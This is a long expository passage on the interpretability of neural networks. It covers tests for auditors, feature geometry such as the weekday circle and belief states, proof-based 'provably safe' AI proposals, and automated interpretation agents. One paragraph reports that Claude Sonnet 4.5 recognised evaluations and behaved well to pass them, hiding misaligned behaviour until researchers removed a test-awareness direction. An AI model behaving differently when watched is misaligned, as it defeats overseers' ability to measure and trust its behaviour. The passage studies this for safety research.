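The evidence on short training is discouraging. In a follow-up to the robot experiment, also called *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried active learning, a standard teaching method in which learners practise instead of only reading or listening. Average accuracy was 65% and didn't differ significantly between people who had active learning, active learning with feedback, or neither. Siu and colleagues also describe earlier research on computer scientists who used a specification language called Z. Short courses helped them read the language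 but not interpret it correctly, and years of experience best predicted accuracy. Training may therefore work, but an afternoon of it probably isn't enough for an auditor.

Better notation helped in one experiment and not in another, perhaps because the tasks were different. Recognising text that fits a pattern is easier than working out whether every possible plan wins, however clear the rules are. The English version of the robot rules also kept the logical structure of the formulas and replaced only the symbols. The card versions of the permutation networks go further by replacing matrices with cards that readers can imagine moving around. Nobody seems to have tested whether this kind of translation helps auditors, but it seems more promising than putting each symbol into words.

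Tools have the clearest support, since a simple note about unusual apartments removed most of the harm from showing people the formula. For robot rules, a program could search for a plan that follows the rules and loses, so readers wouldn't have to imagine one. Siu and colleagues suggest showing people examples alongside the rules, and asking them which of several sets of rules is valid instead of whether one set is. Asking them to choose might reduce the tendency to approve, because they can't approve every option.

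### A test for the auditor

An auditor can find out whether they follow a description by taking a test, but researchers seldom give people such tests. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025), a survey of feature descriptions, reports that the most common check is to have a language model predict a feature's activity from its description. When people take part, they mostly rate whether the description seems correct, readable or plausible. Participants in the robot experiment preferred the English rules without understanding them any better, so such ratings can't replace a test.

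A useful test would have three parts, and someone other than the auditor should set it.

One test is whether the auditor can use the description to predict the feature's value on new inputs without running the network. For the neuron in the card table, the auditor might be asked for the value when the first shuffle puts the card from place 5 in place 4 and the second gets the card for place 1 from place 2. The answer is 2 + 2 = 4. Some of the inputs should be unusual, because a rough idea of the feature may be enough for ordinary ones. The predictions should be checked against the network's actual values. If the auditor applies the description properly and still gets them wrong, the description is at fault.

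**Spot a planted error.** The auditor judges 20 statements about the feature, without knowing that the examiner has made ten of them false. A good false statement fits the first example most people would think of. One such statement is "If the neuron is off, the two shuffles together move the card from place 5 to place 1." The neuron is off in 15 of the 25 combinations in the table, but the statement is true in only five of those 15, because ReLU also turns negative sums into zero. The examiner should score true and false statements separately, because an auditor who approves everything will get all ten true statements right and catch none of the errors. Random guessing has only about a 2% chance of getting 15 or more of the 20 right.

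The examiner should also include a few cases where the description is correct but the feature leads the network to a wrong answer, like the apartment with three bathrooms. For these, the auditor should say what the network's answer ought to be before seeing its actual answer.

The auditor gives a probability that each answer is right. About nine in ten of the answers marked 90% should be correct. An auditor who is equally confident in right and wrong answers, as the logic experts were, can't tell which conclusions need a second opinion.

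The result applies only to that auditor and that description. If several auditors miss the same error, the researcher should rewrite the description and test it on new cases, preferably with people who haven't seen the first version. If only one auditor misses it, a colleague who passed may be able to take over that part of the audit.

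## Trace the formula's terms to things people can name

Neuron 1 in ARC's 432-weight network adds the previous values of neurons 2, 4 and 6, subtracts the previous value of neuron 7 and the latest input, and applies ReLU. An auditor who learns this rule can calculate neuron 1 exactly from those values. But if nobody has explained the other neurons, the auditor knows only how some unknown quantities are related. On this argument, the formula alone doesn't amount to understanding neuron 1, because the auditor still has to find out what neurons 2, 4, 6 and 7 are.

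One reply is to keep replacing each unknown with its own formula until only the inputs are left. This works in ARC's network because the other four neurons all have short descriptions in terms of the inputs. In a large language model, the replacements would run through dozens of layers and end with the network's function written out in full, which nobody can read. An auditor therefore needs to stop partway, at quantities that people already have words for, and only some networks contain such quantities at the right place.

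### A circle with seven names

Days of the week, which language models can represent as points on a circle, are an easy case because people already know both the days and the shape. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for features that take more than one number to describe. They didn't count a pair of numbers as a single feature if it splits into two independent quantities, like latitude and longitude, or into quantities that are never active together. Points on a circle don't split in either way. For example, knowing how far to the right a point is leaves only two possible heights.

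Researchers grouped autoencoder patterns that point in similar directions and examined the activations that each group reproduces. In GPT-2, one group placed the days of the week around a circle in calendar order, and other groups did the same for the months and for the years of the 20th century. Mistral 7B, another language model, also had circles for days and months.

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use these circles by giving them 49 problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 right and Llama 3 8B got 29. GPT-2 got only 8, about as many as it would have by guessing, so a model can have the circle without being able to calculate with it.

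They then changed the day inside the two larger models. They numbered the days from 0 to 6 and assigned day *d* to the point (cos(2π*d*/7), sin(2π*d*/7)). In each problem, they replaced the model's own point with the point for a different day and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the problems. In the early layers, this shifted the model's output towards the answer for the new day almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. This is good evidence that the models use the circle to represent the day.

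The researchers already knew the names of the days and their order, which they could not have learned from the circle alone. Seven evenly spaced points look the same after any of seven rotations, with or without a reflection, so there are 14 ways to assign the days in order. An auditor who had only the shape could see that one point is two steps from another but not which one is Monday. However, once the auditor knows which days any two points represent, they can work out the other five from the circle. The relocation argument is right that the formula leaves something unnamed, but it doesn't account for the reduction from seven names to two.

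The method also found groups that nobody has named. Engels and colleagues scored 1,000 groups in GPT-2 on how well they resist splitting, and the weekday group ranked ninth. The researchers aren't sure whether they failed to interpret some of the high-scoring groups or whether there was little to interpret.

### The spaces between the names

The seven days of the week account for only seven of the circle's infinitely many points. Engels and colleagues found that the phrase "very early on Monday" shifts Monday's point slightly towards Sunday, and they took this as a sign that the circle represents continuous time. If so, the point halfway between Monday and Tuesday might stand for midnight.

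Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this, mainly in a later version of Llama, and found little support for it. Naming a time of day moved a day's point by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are at least 44° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. They then asked the model to complete sentences like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Pushing Wednesday's point up to halfway towards a neighbouring day changed the predicted time by about a minute at most. A push of the same size in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours, so the model does represent the time of day, but off the circle.

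The space between two days doesn't seem to represent doubt about the day either. In sentences like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", greater doubt moved the activation towards the centre of the circle rather than around it towards the other day. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted the effect of the preceding text, the activations from nearly 33,000 web page excerpts formed seven clusters. They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle.

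The formula (cos(2π*d*/7), sin(2π*d*/7)) gives a point for *d* = 0.5 as well as for *d* = 1, but nobody has yet found anything that the point for *d* = 0.5 represents. An auditor who assumed that every point on the curve had a meaning would probably be wrong about the points between days. Gupta and colleagues studied only weekdays, which are discrete, so their result may not carry over to colours or temperatures, which vary continuously.

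### Beliefs about a hidden process

The points are harder to name in an experiment from *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024). Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained small networks on symbols from an artificial process that moves between hidden states and emits a symbol at each move. A network receives only the symbols. To predict them as well as possible, it has to track how likely each hidden state is. Shai and colleagues call this set of probabilities a *belief state*.

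One of their processes repeats the pattern 0, 1, random digit. Suppose an observer starts watching at an unknown point and sees a 0. The new belief state follows from a short calculation:

1. Before the 0 appeared, each of the three positions in the pattern had a probability of 1/3.
2. If the fixed 0 was due, a 0 was certain. This possibility gets a weight of 1/3.
3. If the fixed 1 was due, a 0 was impossible, so this possibility gets a weight of zero.
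4. If the random digit was due, a 0 had an even chance. This possibility gets a weight of 1/6.
5. The weights add up to 1/2. Dividing by this total gives a 2/3 chance that the fixed 1 comes next and a 1/3 chance that the fixed 0 does.

With three hidden states, every belief state is a point in a triangle, and each corner stands for certainty about one state. For their main experiment, Shai and colleagues chose a process whose possible belief states form a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller and smaller copies of itself. They calculated the fractal from the process and looked for it in a network trained on the process's output. They estimated each of the three probabilities as a weighted sum of the network's 64 activations, and the estimates closely reproduced the fractal. When they shuffled which belief state went with which activations, the pattern collapsed to the centre of the triangle,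 so the fitting method alone hadn't created it.

The researchers knew the whole process beforehand. Someone with the same activations but no knowledge of the process could not have known which probabilities to look for or what a corner of the triangle meant. Even the researchers have no everyday names for the hidden states, which they know only by the rules for moving between them.

The fractal in the main experiment can be described more simply, though. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* that for this process, the belief state and the probabilities of the next symbol can each be calculated from the other with weighted sums. An auditor could therefore describe each point by how likely each of the three symbols is to come next, without mentioning hidden states. This doesn't work for another of Shai and colleagues'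 processes, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ. For that process, distances between belief states accounted for 95% of the variation in distances inside the network, compared with only 31% for distances between next-symbol probabilities.

Shai and colleagues didn't test whether their networks use the belief states. Balcells and colleagues tested this in six publicly available language models that hadn't been trained on these processes. They gave the models 20,000 symbols at a time from 40 processes and found the predicted shapes in the activations. They then replaced the belief state at the last ten positions with a different one. In the later layers, this moved the model's prediction towards what the new belief state implied, and inserting a random belief state didn't have the same effect. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) reports a similar result from replacing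 a network's belief about one agent, after the network had been trained on interacting agents.

These interventions make it much more likely that the models use the shape. They can't fully separate the belief state from the next-symbol probabilities, because changing one usually changes the other. Balcells and colleagues haven't established whether the additional information affects later predictions.

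Nobody knows the process that generates ordinary text. Shai and colleagues expect that the belief states of this process would have more dimensions than a model's activations and would be impractical to calculate. If an auditor found a fractal in a chatbot's activations, an exact formula for its shape would barely weaken the relocation argument.

### Counting characters in a line

In a third case, the quantity had a familiar name, but the researchers first had to work out which quantity it was. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives only a list of tokens, so it can't see when a line is nearly full, as a person can. In one example, lines can have up to 50 characters and the current one has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten more, including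 its space and full stop, so the model starts a new line.

Gurnee and colleagues found ten features that respond to how many characters the line already contains. Each covers a range, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and usually two are active at once. They also averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of the variation between them. The ten features are markers spaced along this curve, so a reader can replace the ten descriptions with the single statement that position on the curve represents the number of characters in the line.

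The curve also simplifies the next step, in which the model compares the count with the line's maximum width. The width has a similar curve, and one attention head (a part of the model that looks back at earlier tokens) rotates the curves so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The match is therefore strongest when the line is almost full. Described in terms of separate features, the same step is a long list of how strongly each count feature interacts with each width feature. Gurnee and colleagues call the burden of such lists a "complexity tax". After they found one head that rotates the curves, the geometric account also helped them predict that the model would need others. They then found several, which respond at different distances from the end of the line.

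They tested the account in three ways:

- They removed the six dimensions from the activations. This had a large effect only where the text had a line break next.
- They changed the count within those dimensions, which changed whether the model broke the line before "aluminum".
- They inserted the characters "@@" into the text. In records of changes to computer code, these characters can mark a new place to start counting, and some of the heads that normally look back to the last line break also look at them. The insertion disrupted the line break, while most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect.

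An auditor could use the description even though it isn't exact, because anyone can count the characters in a line and check. When Gurnee and colleagues tried to read the count from the activations, they were typically off by about five characters.

The researchers already knew what a character count is and how to calculate one for any text, but they didn't know which counts the model kept. When they first searched the activations without using features, they looked for the wrong quantities, such as a mixture of the line's width and the position in the text. The features then gave them better ideas, although at first dozens of features seemed only vaguely related to line breaks. These features' roles became clear only when the researchers tested them on text with known line widths. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* reports a similar problem in other models, where automatic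 labels often miss what the features do in counting.

Having the right name didn't guarantee the right formula either. The model uses the curve to represent the character count, but a simple weighted sum of the activations also predicts the count very well, which could suggest that the model stores it along a straight line. Gurnee and colleagues consider this kind of analysis straightforward for familiar continuous quantities but difficult for concepts that nobody knows how to measure.

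### How new terms become familiar

So far the names have come from outside the network, but people may also come to understand a feature with no existing name by learning a new concept. Some concepts began as relations between unknowns. Mathematicians define the imaginary unit *i* by the equation *i*² = −1, which no real number satisfies and which −*i* satisfies too. Students come to understand *i* by calculating with it, and later by learning that multiplying by it rotates a point by a quarter turn around the origin. A good definition can therefore help people begin to understand something, provided they can use it.

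In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people should make up new words for the concepts that AI systems use. They think a familiar label encourages researchers to assume that a model's concept matches the human one. If a feature responds roughly to positive and negative sentiment, a new word would remind researchers that it may differ from sentiment in ways they haven't discovered.

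In their view, a useful word also has to be at the right level of detail. Nobody needs a word for the exact positions of the chairs around one person's table, because people would almost never use it. An exact description of one neuron in one network may be too specific in the same way. The weekday circle is more promising because it appears in several models.

Some people would object that existing words are enough, since a long description can cover any new concept. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible but say it would be cumbersome, like describing a house every time instead of saying "house". A short word also combines with others, as in "houseboat". This is a good argument for abbreviating a description that people already understand, but it doesn't show that a new word helps when nobody has such a description.

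Their experiments illustrate the difference. They added new words to the vocabulary of Google's language model Gemma and trained only the numbers that represent each new word, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Two of the words taught the model human concepts. The first made it much more likely to write answers of a requested length, and the second made its answers more varied. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma normally favours 5 and 7 so heavily that 100 guesses would include a randomly chosen number only about 20% of the time. The second word greatly increased its chances of finding the number.

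Gemma scored its own answers, and the researchers trained a third word to stand for whatever distinguished the high-scoring answers from the low-scoring ones. Gemma wrote an enthusiastic tiramisu recipe when they asked for one that was "extremely" this word, but refused on safety grounds when they asked for one that was "extremely not" this word. The average scores for "extremely" and "extremely not" were 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5.

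People did learn something about Gemma's standards from this, namely that it tends to give refusals low scores. But they learned it by reading the answers and describing them in ordinary English. The new word helped produce the answers, but by itself it only referred to the concept. Hewitt and colleagues say that being able to refer to a concept isn't the same as understanding it, and they expect people to learn only concepts slightly beyond what they already know.

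### Teaching chess without words

People may also be able to learn a machine's concept without having a word for it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried this with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. They searched its activations for directions that help explain its plans, and kept those that another program could learn from examples and that were easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's games than from human games.

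Their students were four of the world's best players: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player worked on three or four concepts. They first solved four puzzles for each concept, then studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for the same puzzles, and finally solved four new puzzles for each concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues reported the scores without saying which player was which:

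| Player | Correct before | Correct after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 42 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 25 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 16 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6 |

All four players improved, but the numbers are small. The first three were each given 12 puzzles before and 12 after, and the fourth was given 16 and 16, so the percentage gains amount to five, three, two and one puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the new puzzles may have been easier. The study also had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. The results suggest that strong players can pick up some of these concepts, but are far from proving it.

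The players' comments add some support. In one position, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop only to provoke a pawn move, then retreats the bishop to a square it could have gone to immediately. The pawn move weakens the opponent's king and makes a queen sacrifice possible a few moves later. The player given this puzzle moved the bishop directly, but recognised the point of the detour after seeing the calculations. The player solved none of the four puzzles for this concept beforehand and two of the four new ones afterwards.

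Schut and colleagues have no word for this concept, so they describe it as improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's, combined with exploiting tactical weaknesses. They also measured strong links between it and two concepts chess players already have, gaining space and recapturing pieces. Each part of the description has a name, but the description could apply to a lot of good chess, and the puzzles apparently conveyed something more specific.

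### Using a concept and saying what it is

A player who finds AlphaZero's moves in new positions can use the concept behind them, at least to some extent, but stating the concept takes something more. Similarly, most people can tell whether a sentence in their own language is grammatical, but few can state the rules. It would be odd to say they don't understand the sentence, though they may not understand the grammar.

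People can also mention a move or read a rule without using it well. In the final round of puzzles, the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move but chose a different one. Schut and colleagues suspect that they went back to more familiar strategies. Many participants in the robot experiment could read the rules but failed to see that some plans that followed them would still lose.

Using a concept is probably better evidence of understanding than defining it, since anyone can repeat a definition, but an auditor usually needs to be able to define it too. A grandmaster's feeling that a move is right can be checked only against AlphaZero or another strong program, and it gives a second auditor no claim to dispute. Someone who says "this feature is the number of characters in the line" has made a claim that others can test on their own examples. A stated definition also makes it easier to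 predict where a concept will fail, such as on the very long lists that caused errors in OpenAI's sparse model.

Puzzles and definitions could be used together. An auditor might learn to recognise a feature from examples, write a rule for it, and then look for inputs where the rule and their own judgement disagree. Schut and colleagues suggest a similar approach for chess, where players would try their own moves and see how AlphaZero responds.

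### When a new term is worth having

A new name for an exactly described feature is useful if people who learn it can apply it to cases they haven't seen. Calling neuron 7's value the "drawdown" meets this condition, because anyone who knows the definition can work out that the drawdown after the inputs 4, 9 and 6 is 3. A made-up word for "whatever neuron 9 computes" doesn't meet the condition, because people would have to run the network to find the value.

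The definition also has to end in things the learner already knows, which can be the network's inputs and outputs, everyday concepts, or other new terms the learner has mastered. A long chain of definitions is acceptable if it ends in such things, but defining two features only in terms of each other is not, because neither definition does.

Researchers should say which parts of the formula stand for something. They should warn readers that the spaces between the days on the weekday circle probably mean nothing, and describe the process that gives the corners of a triangle of belief states their meaning. Otherwise, a reader may attach a sensible meaning to a part of the shape that the network never uses.

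An experiment should also show that changing the quantity changes the network's behavior as the definition implies. Otherwise the term may describe a pattern in the activations that has no effect on the output. The weekday and line-break studies tested this directly, while the belief-state research was followed by such a test two years later.

Finally, the term should save more effort than it takes to learn. "Character count" replaced ten features and simplified the account of how the model uses them. A term for one neuron in one network would rarely be worth learning unless that neuron controls something important. Until a new term meets these conditions, a plain identifier such as "neuron 9" is safer, because it doesn't imply that anyone knows what the neuron represents.

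## Decide whether the description can be relied on without being understood

An auditor may fail every test of whether they understand a formula, or be unable to trace its terms to anything with a name. The formula could still be useful if a computer can confirm that it is correct. People rely on calculators without following the long division, and some researchers think society could rely on powerful AI systems in a similar way.

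### What a proof checker does

A formal proof is a list of statements in a precise notation. Each statement is an assumption, a definition, or the result of applying a fixed rule to earlier lines. A *proof checker* is a program that tests each line in turn. For example, this proof shows that neuron 7 in ARC's network, with rounded weights, is never negative:

1. ReLU(*y*) ≥ 0 for every number *y*. (This follows from the definition of ReLU.)
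2. The value of neuron 7 is ReLU(*m* − *x*). (This is part of the definition of the network, where *m* is the previous sum of neurons 2 and 4 and *x* is the latest input.)
3. ReLU(*m* − *x*) ≥ 0. (This is line 1 with *m* − *x* in place of *y*.)
4. The value of neuron 7 is at least 0. (This is line 3, with one expression replaced by its equal from line 2.)

To check line 3, the program puts *m* − *x* into line 1 and compares the result with line 3, symbol by symbol, so nobody has to know what a neuron is. A real proof may have millions of lines, but each check is about this simple, so the checker can be short. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) gives the example of a 300-line program that can check proofs from all of mainstream mathematics. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking it is still quick and doesn't require trusting the proof's author.

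A person still has to understand the last line and all of the proof's assumptions. Line 2 is a claim about a particular network. If someone copies a weight incorrectly, the checker will still accept the proof, but it will be about a different network. Even without that mistake, this proof covers only the rounded copy.

A theorem can also be true only because its condition can never be met. "The network is right whenever the latest input is above 3 and below 2" is true of every network, because no number is both above 3 and below 2. A proof checker would accept a proof of it, but an auditor who read only "verified" would learn nothing about the network.

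### Proposals for provably safe AI

Tegmark and Omohundro want AI systems to write programs and prove them safe, while people keep control of the proof checker. Neural networks would first learn a task. Other AI systems would then turn what the networks had learned into ordinary code and prove that the code meets a *specification*, a precise statement of what it must and must not do. Secure hardware would refuse to run any code without a valid proof. The final program would usually not be a neural network, because Tegmark and Omohundro expect the inside of a language model to be too messy to verify. Their plan depends on mechanistic interpretability, but nobody would have to read the results.

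"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" argues that mathematical proof may be the only way to guarantee control of very capable AI. A computer has a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful adversary may find it. This shows at most that a proof exists whenever the property holds. The proof could be as long as a list of every state the computer can be in, which nobody could write down, so failing to find a proof is weak evidence of a flaw.

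*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader family of proposals with three components: a mathematical model of the world, a safety specification, and a verifier that shows the AI system meets the specification in that model. The paper ranks verifiers by the strength of their guarantees. The top level is a proof short enough for people to read, but according to a footnote, the level below is enough for formal proofs, because people need to understand only the proof checker's code.

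The guarantee depends on how accurate the model of the world is. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe for *n* steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With one chance in a thousand of an error per step, this lower bound is 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a similar worry from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who thinks a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories.

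An auditor may have even more trouble with the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that specifications get harder to write as a system's tasks become more open-ended. Their example is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, so the world model would have to be very detailed. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but then someone would need a reliable way to find out what it believes, which is an interpretability problem.

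One of their intermediate options is a specification written in logic, in which neural networks that nobody has interpreted define some of the terms. Suppose the specification is "the system never causes harm" and a network determines what counts as harm. The auditor can easily read the sentence but doesn't know what it rules out until somebody explains the network, so even with a proof, the original difficulty remains in the specification.

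This doesn't always happen. The specification for ARC's network is "pick the position of the second-largest number", which is far easier to understand than 432 weights. Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of a computer that nobody can access without valid credentials, and Dalrymple and colleagues mention a DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain pathogens. A complete system can also be easier to specify than its parts. For example, engineers can state what it means for a self-driving car to be safe without having a formula for what a pedestrian looks like on camera.

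Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the system should do, so this difficulty isn't unique to theirs. They suggest that AI systems could help by finding cases where two candidate specifications disagree. This would be useful, because people in Siu and colleagues' experiments often approved rules that allowed the robots to lose. Proof is a good substitute for understanding when the specification is short and refers to things people can name, but otherwise the auditor is only replacing one description that is hard to understand with another.

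### Proofs and understanding in mathematics

Mathematicians have argued about this since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Their proof relied on a computer to check well over a thousand arrangements, too many to check by hand. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that nobody could read through and check the whole proof, as mathematicians do with ordinary ones, so accepting it meant accepting something like experimental evidence. Formal proof checkers have made this less worrying, because people now need to trust only a small program and the machine it runs on.

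In a 1994 essay, the mathematician William Thurston wrote that the unease came from mathematicians' desire to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about it. He thought the purpose of their work was to advance this kind of understanding.

A more recent case separates the two very clearly. The Jacobian conjecture is about rules that use polynomials to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. Suppose such a rule never sends two points that are very close together to the same place. The conjecture was that it then never sends any two points to the same place, however far apart they are. In July 2026, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Harvard used the AI model Claude Fable 5 to show that this is false. The counterexample turns (*x*, *y*, *z*) into three new numbers:

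- *u*³*z* + *y*²*uv*
- *y* + 3*xu*²*z* + 3*xy*²*v*
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

where *u* = 1 + *xy* and *v* = 4 + 3*xy*. Anyone can check with school arithmetic that the points (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) both go to (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second point, *u* and *v* are both −1/2, so the first new number is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. A longer but routine calculation shows that the rule never merges points that are very close together. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, verified the result with the proof checker Isabelle in an entry dated the day after the announcement.

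None of this explains why the example works. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao writes that in this form it looks like a massive miracle. The routine calculation could produce a polynomial with more than a thousand terms, and every one of them cancels except the number −2. Tao set out to rewrite a later geometric explanation with as few miracles as possible. Its main idea is to multiply polynomials:

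1. Take a linear polynomial, which has one root, and a quadratic one, which has two. Their product is a cubic with three roots.
2. Someone who sees only the cubic can't tell which root came from the linear factor. If the roots are 1, 2 and 5, there are three possibilities, so three different pairs of factors have the same product.
3. Suppose we already know that the linear factor's root is close to 2. If the cubic's roots are 1.01, 2.02 and 4.98, the root we want must be 2.02. Pairs that are close together therefore have different products, as long as the two factors never share a root and we fix how they are scaled.
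4. These pairs have too many dimensions, so restrict them to a three-dimensional slice. For a well-chosen slice, a polynomial change of variables turns it into ordinary three-dimensional space, and multiplication becomes a rule like the one above.

Someone who has followed this explanation can see why the rule fails globally but not locally, and why three points share an output. They also know what to vary to look for other examples. The three formulas are exact, short and easy to check, but they show none of this. The explanation is still incomplete. Tao verifies step 4 with a calculation but says he has no completely satisfactory geometric reason for it. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen give a different explanation of which combinations of *x*, *y* and *z* appear in the formulas, but they don't explain the coefficients.

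The comparison supports the idea that people can rely on a result before they understand it. But mathematicians had understood the statement of the Jacobian conjecture for decades, so they knew what the calculation had settled. An auditor with a verified theorem about a chatbot may not have this advantage, because the terms of the theorem may be obscure.

### Handing the interpretation to an AI

Most descriptions of features are in ordinary language, so a proof checker can't test them. An auditor could instead ask another AI system to work out what a feature does. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes one such system, InterpAgent. If a user asks for features related to Spanish, for example, one agent searches for features that are more active on Spanish text than on other text. A second agent proposes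 several explanations of a feature, writes 12 prompts that should activate it and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, runs them through the model and revises the explanations that do badly.

One feature was first labeled "Knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". After revision, the best explanation was informal French in discussions of technical problems. The first label had not mentioned French. For another feature, explanations about computer code and about medical research scored about equally well, and the system reported that the feature probably had several meanings. The system also found some of the neurons that Gao and colleagues had identified by hand in OpenAI's sparse model.

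Marin-Llobet and Ferrando ranked the explanations by their average position on seven scores. A language model makes the judgements behind four of these, such as whether an example fits the explanation. A fifth compares the wording of the explanation with the wording of the examples, and the last two measure how far the feature's activity differs between the two groups of prompts. They then counted how often the original label came first and how often a revised explanation did:

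| Model that wrote the explanations | Features | Original label first | A revised explanation first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 37% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 21% | 79% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 17% | 83% |

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando conclude that revision consistently improves on the original labels, but the table is much weaker evidence for this than it looks, because each original label competed against up to four revised explanations. If there were always four and the ranking were random, a revised explanation would come first 80% of the time. The results for Gemini and Claude are close to that, and the result for GPT-4o mini is well below it. The win rates therefore don't show that revision usually helps, though the French example shows that it can.

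It is also unclear who ends up understanding the feature. If a person reads the explanation and can then predict when the feature will be active, that person has learned something, even if an AI system wrote the explanation. If the explanation goes straight to another program that approves or blocks the model, perhaps nobody understands the feature. The second program might work well, but people would be relying on its track record, as they would with an oracle.

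Delegating to an interpreter is also riskier than delegating to a proof checker. The checker is a small program that people can inspect, and it is independent of whoever wrote the proof. When one language model explains a feature and another grades the explanation, the two may have the same blind spots. Barez and colleagues warn that an automated explainer can repeat one systematic error across every feature it analyses, and that people can trust its reports too much because they look rigorous. They suggest having experts review a random sample of explanations, perhaps 5%, and testing the system on features researchers already understand.

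Sampling gives a good estimate of how often the explanations are wrong but is unlikely to find any particular mistake. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 explanations are wrong. A 5% sample would contain about five of them and miss the other 95, one of which could describe the feature that matters most. The features with the greatest effect on risky behaviour therefore need a separate human check.

### How much understanding is enough

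Researchers disagree about whether to keep trying to understand networks completely. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved away from this goal. The team now chooses a practical problem, finds a version it can test on current models, and tries the simplest methods first.

In its main example, Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, and the rate unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in its activations associated with recognising a test. When they subtracted that direction, the rate rose to about 8%. Their understanding of the model was very incomplete, but it was enough to show that the 0% was misleading.

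Google DeepMind was also disappointed by its work on sparse autoencoders. The team had spent much of 2024 on them, mostly measuring how accurately they reconstructed activations, and found it hard to say what a smaller reconstruction error meant. It had expected detectors built from readable features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. When researchers switch off one part of a model, other parts often compensate, which also makes it hard to tell what the first part did.

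Leo Gao, first author on OpenAI's sparse model work, argues the opposite in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares practical methods to fixing broken software by changing settings until it works. The fix may hold for a while, but someone who doesn't know why it worked can't tell when it will stop. He compares full understanding to using a debugger, which lets programmers see what the software is doing and often shows that several of their assumptions were wrong. Gao admits that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests of understanding he can think of. He proposes starting with easier tests and gradually making them harder.

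A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* objects that no person could keep all the detail of a capable AI system in mind. Gao's supporters might reply that a person needs only the details relevant to one question, but the commenter points out that being certain of the answer also requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the system invalidates it. This is a strong objection to making complete understanding the goal, though a partial explanation can still be much more reliable than none.

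In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, another reader argues that practical tests can be the wrong guide to basic research, since Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted what their theories would be useful for. This is true, but it doesn't help anyone identify which basic research will succeed.

Later work has found problems for both sides. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) attributes the detectors' failure on unfamiliar data to training data that didn't determine which features should carry over to new situations, not to sparse autoencoders themselves. If that is right, success on a practical task doesn't show that a method will work elsewhere, which is close to Gao's complaint.

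*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* showed that Gao's own approach can produce a small, readable circuit that behaves differently from the full model. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, found a related flaw in how researchers score circuits. The usual scoring method replaces all the signals outside the circuit, which changes the conditions the circuit works in. In 13% to 24% of their comparisons between circuits of equal size, the circuit that reproduced the model's behaviour less well scored higher. Making the tests stricter, as Gao recommends, won't be enough if the tests give the worse circuit a higher score.

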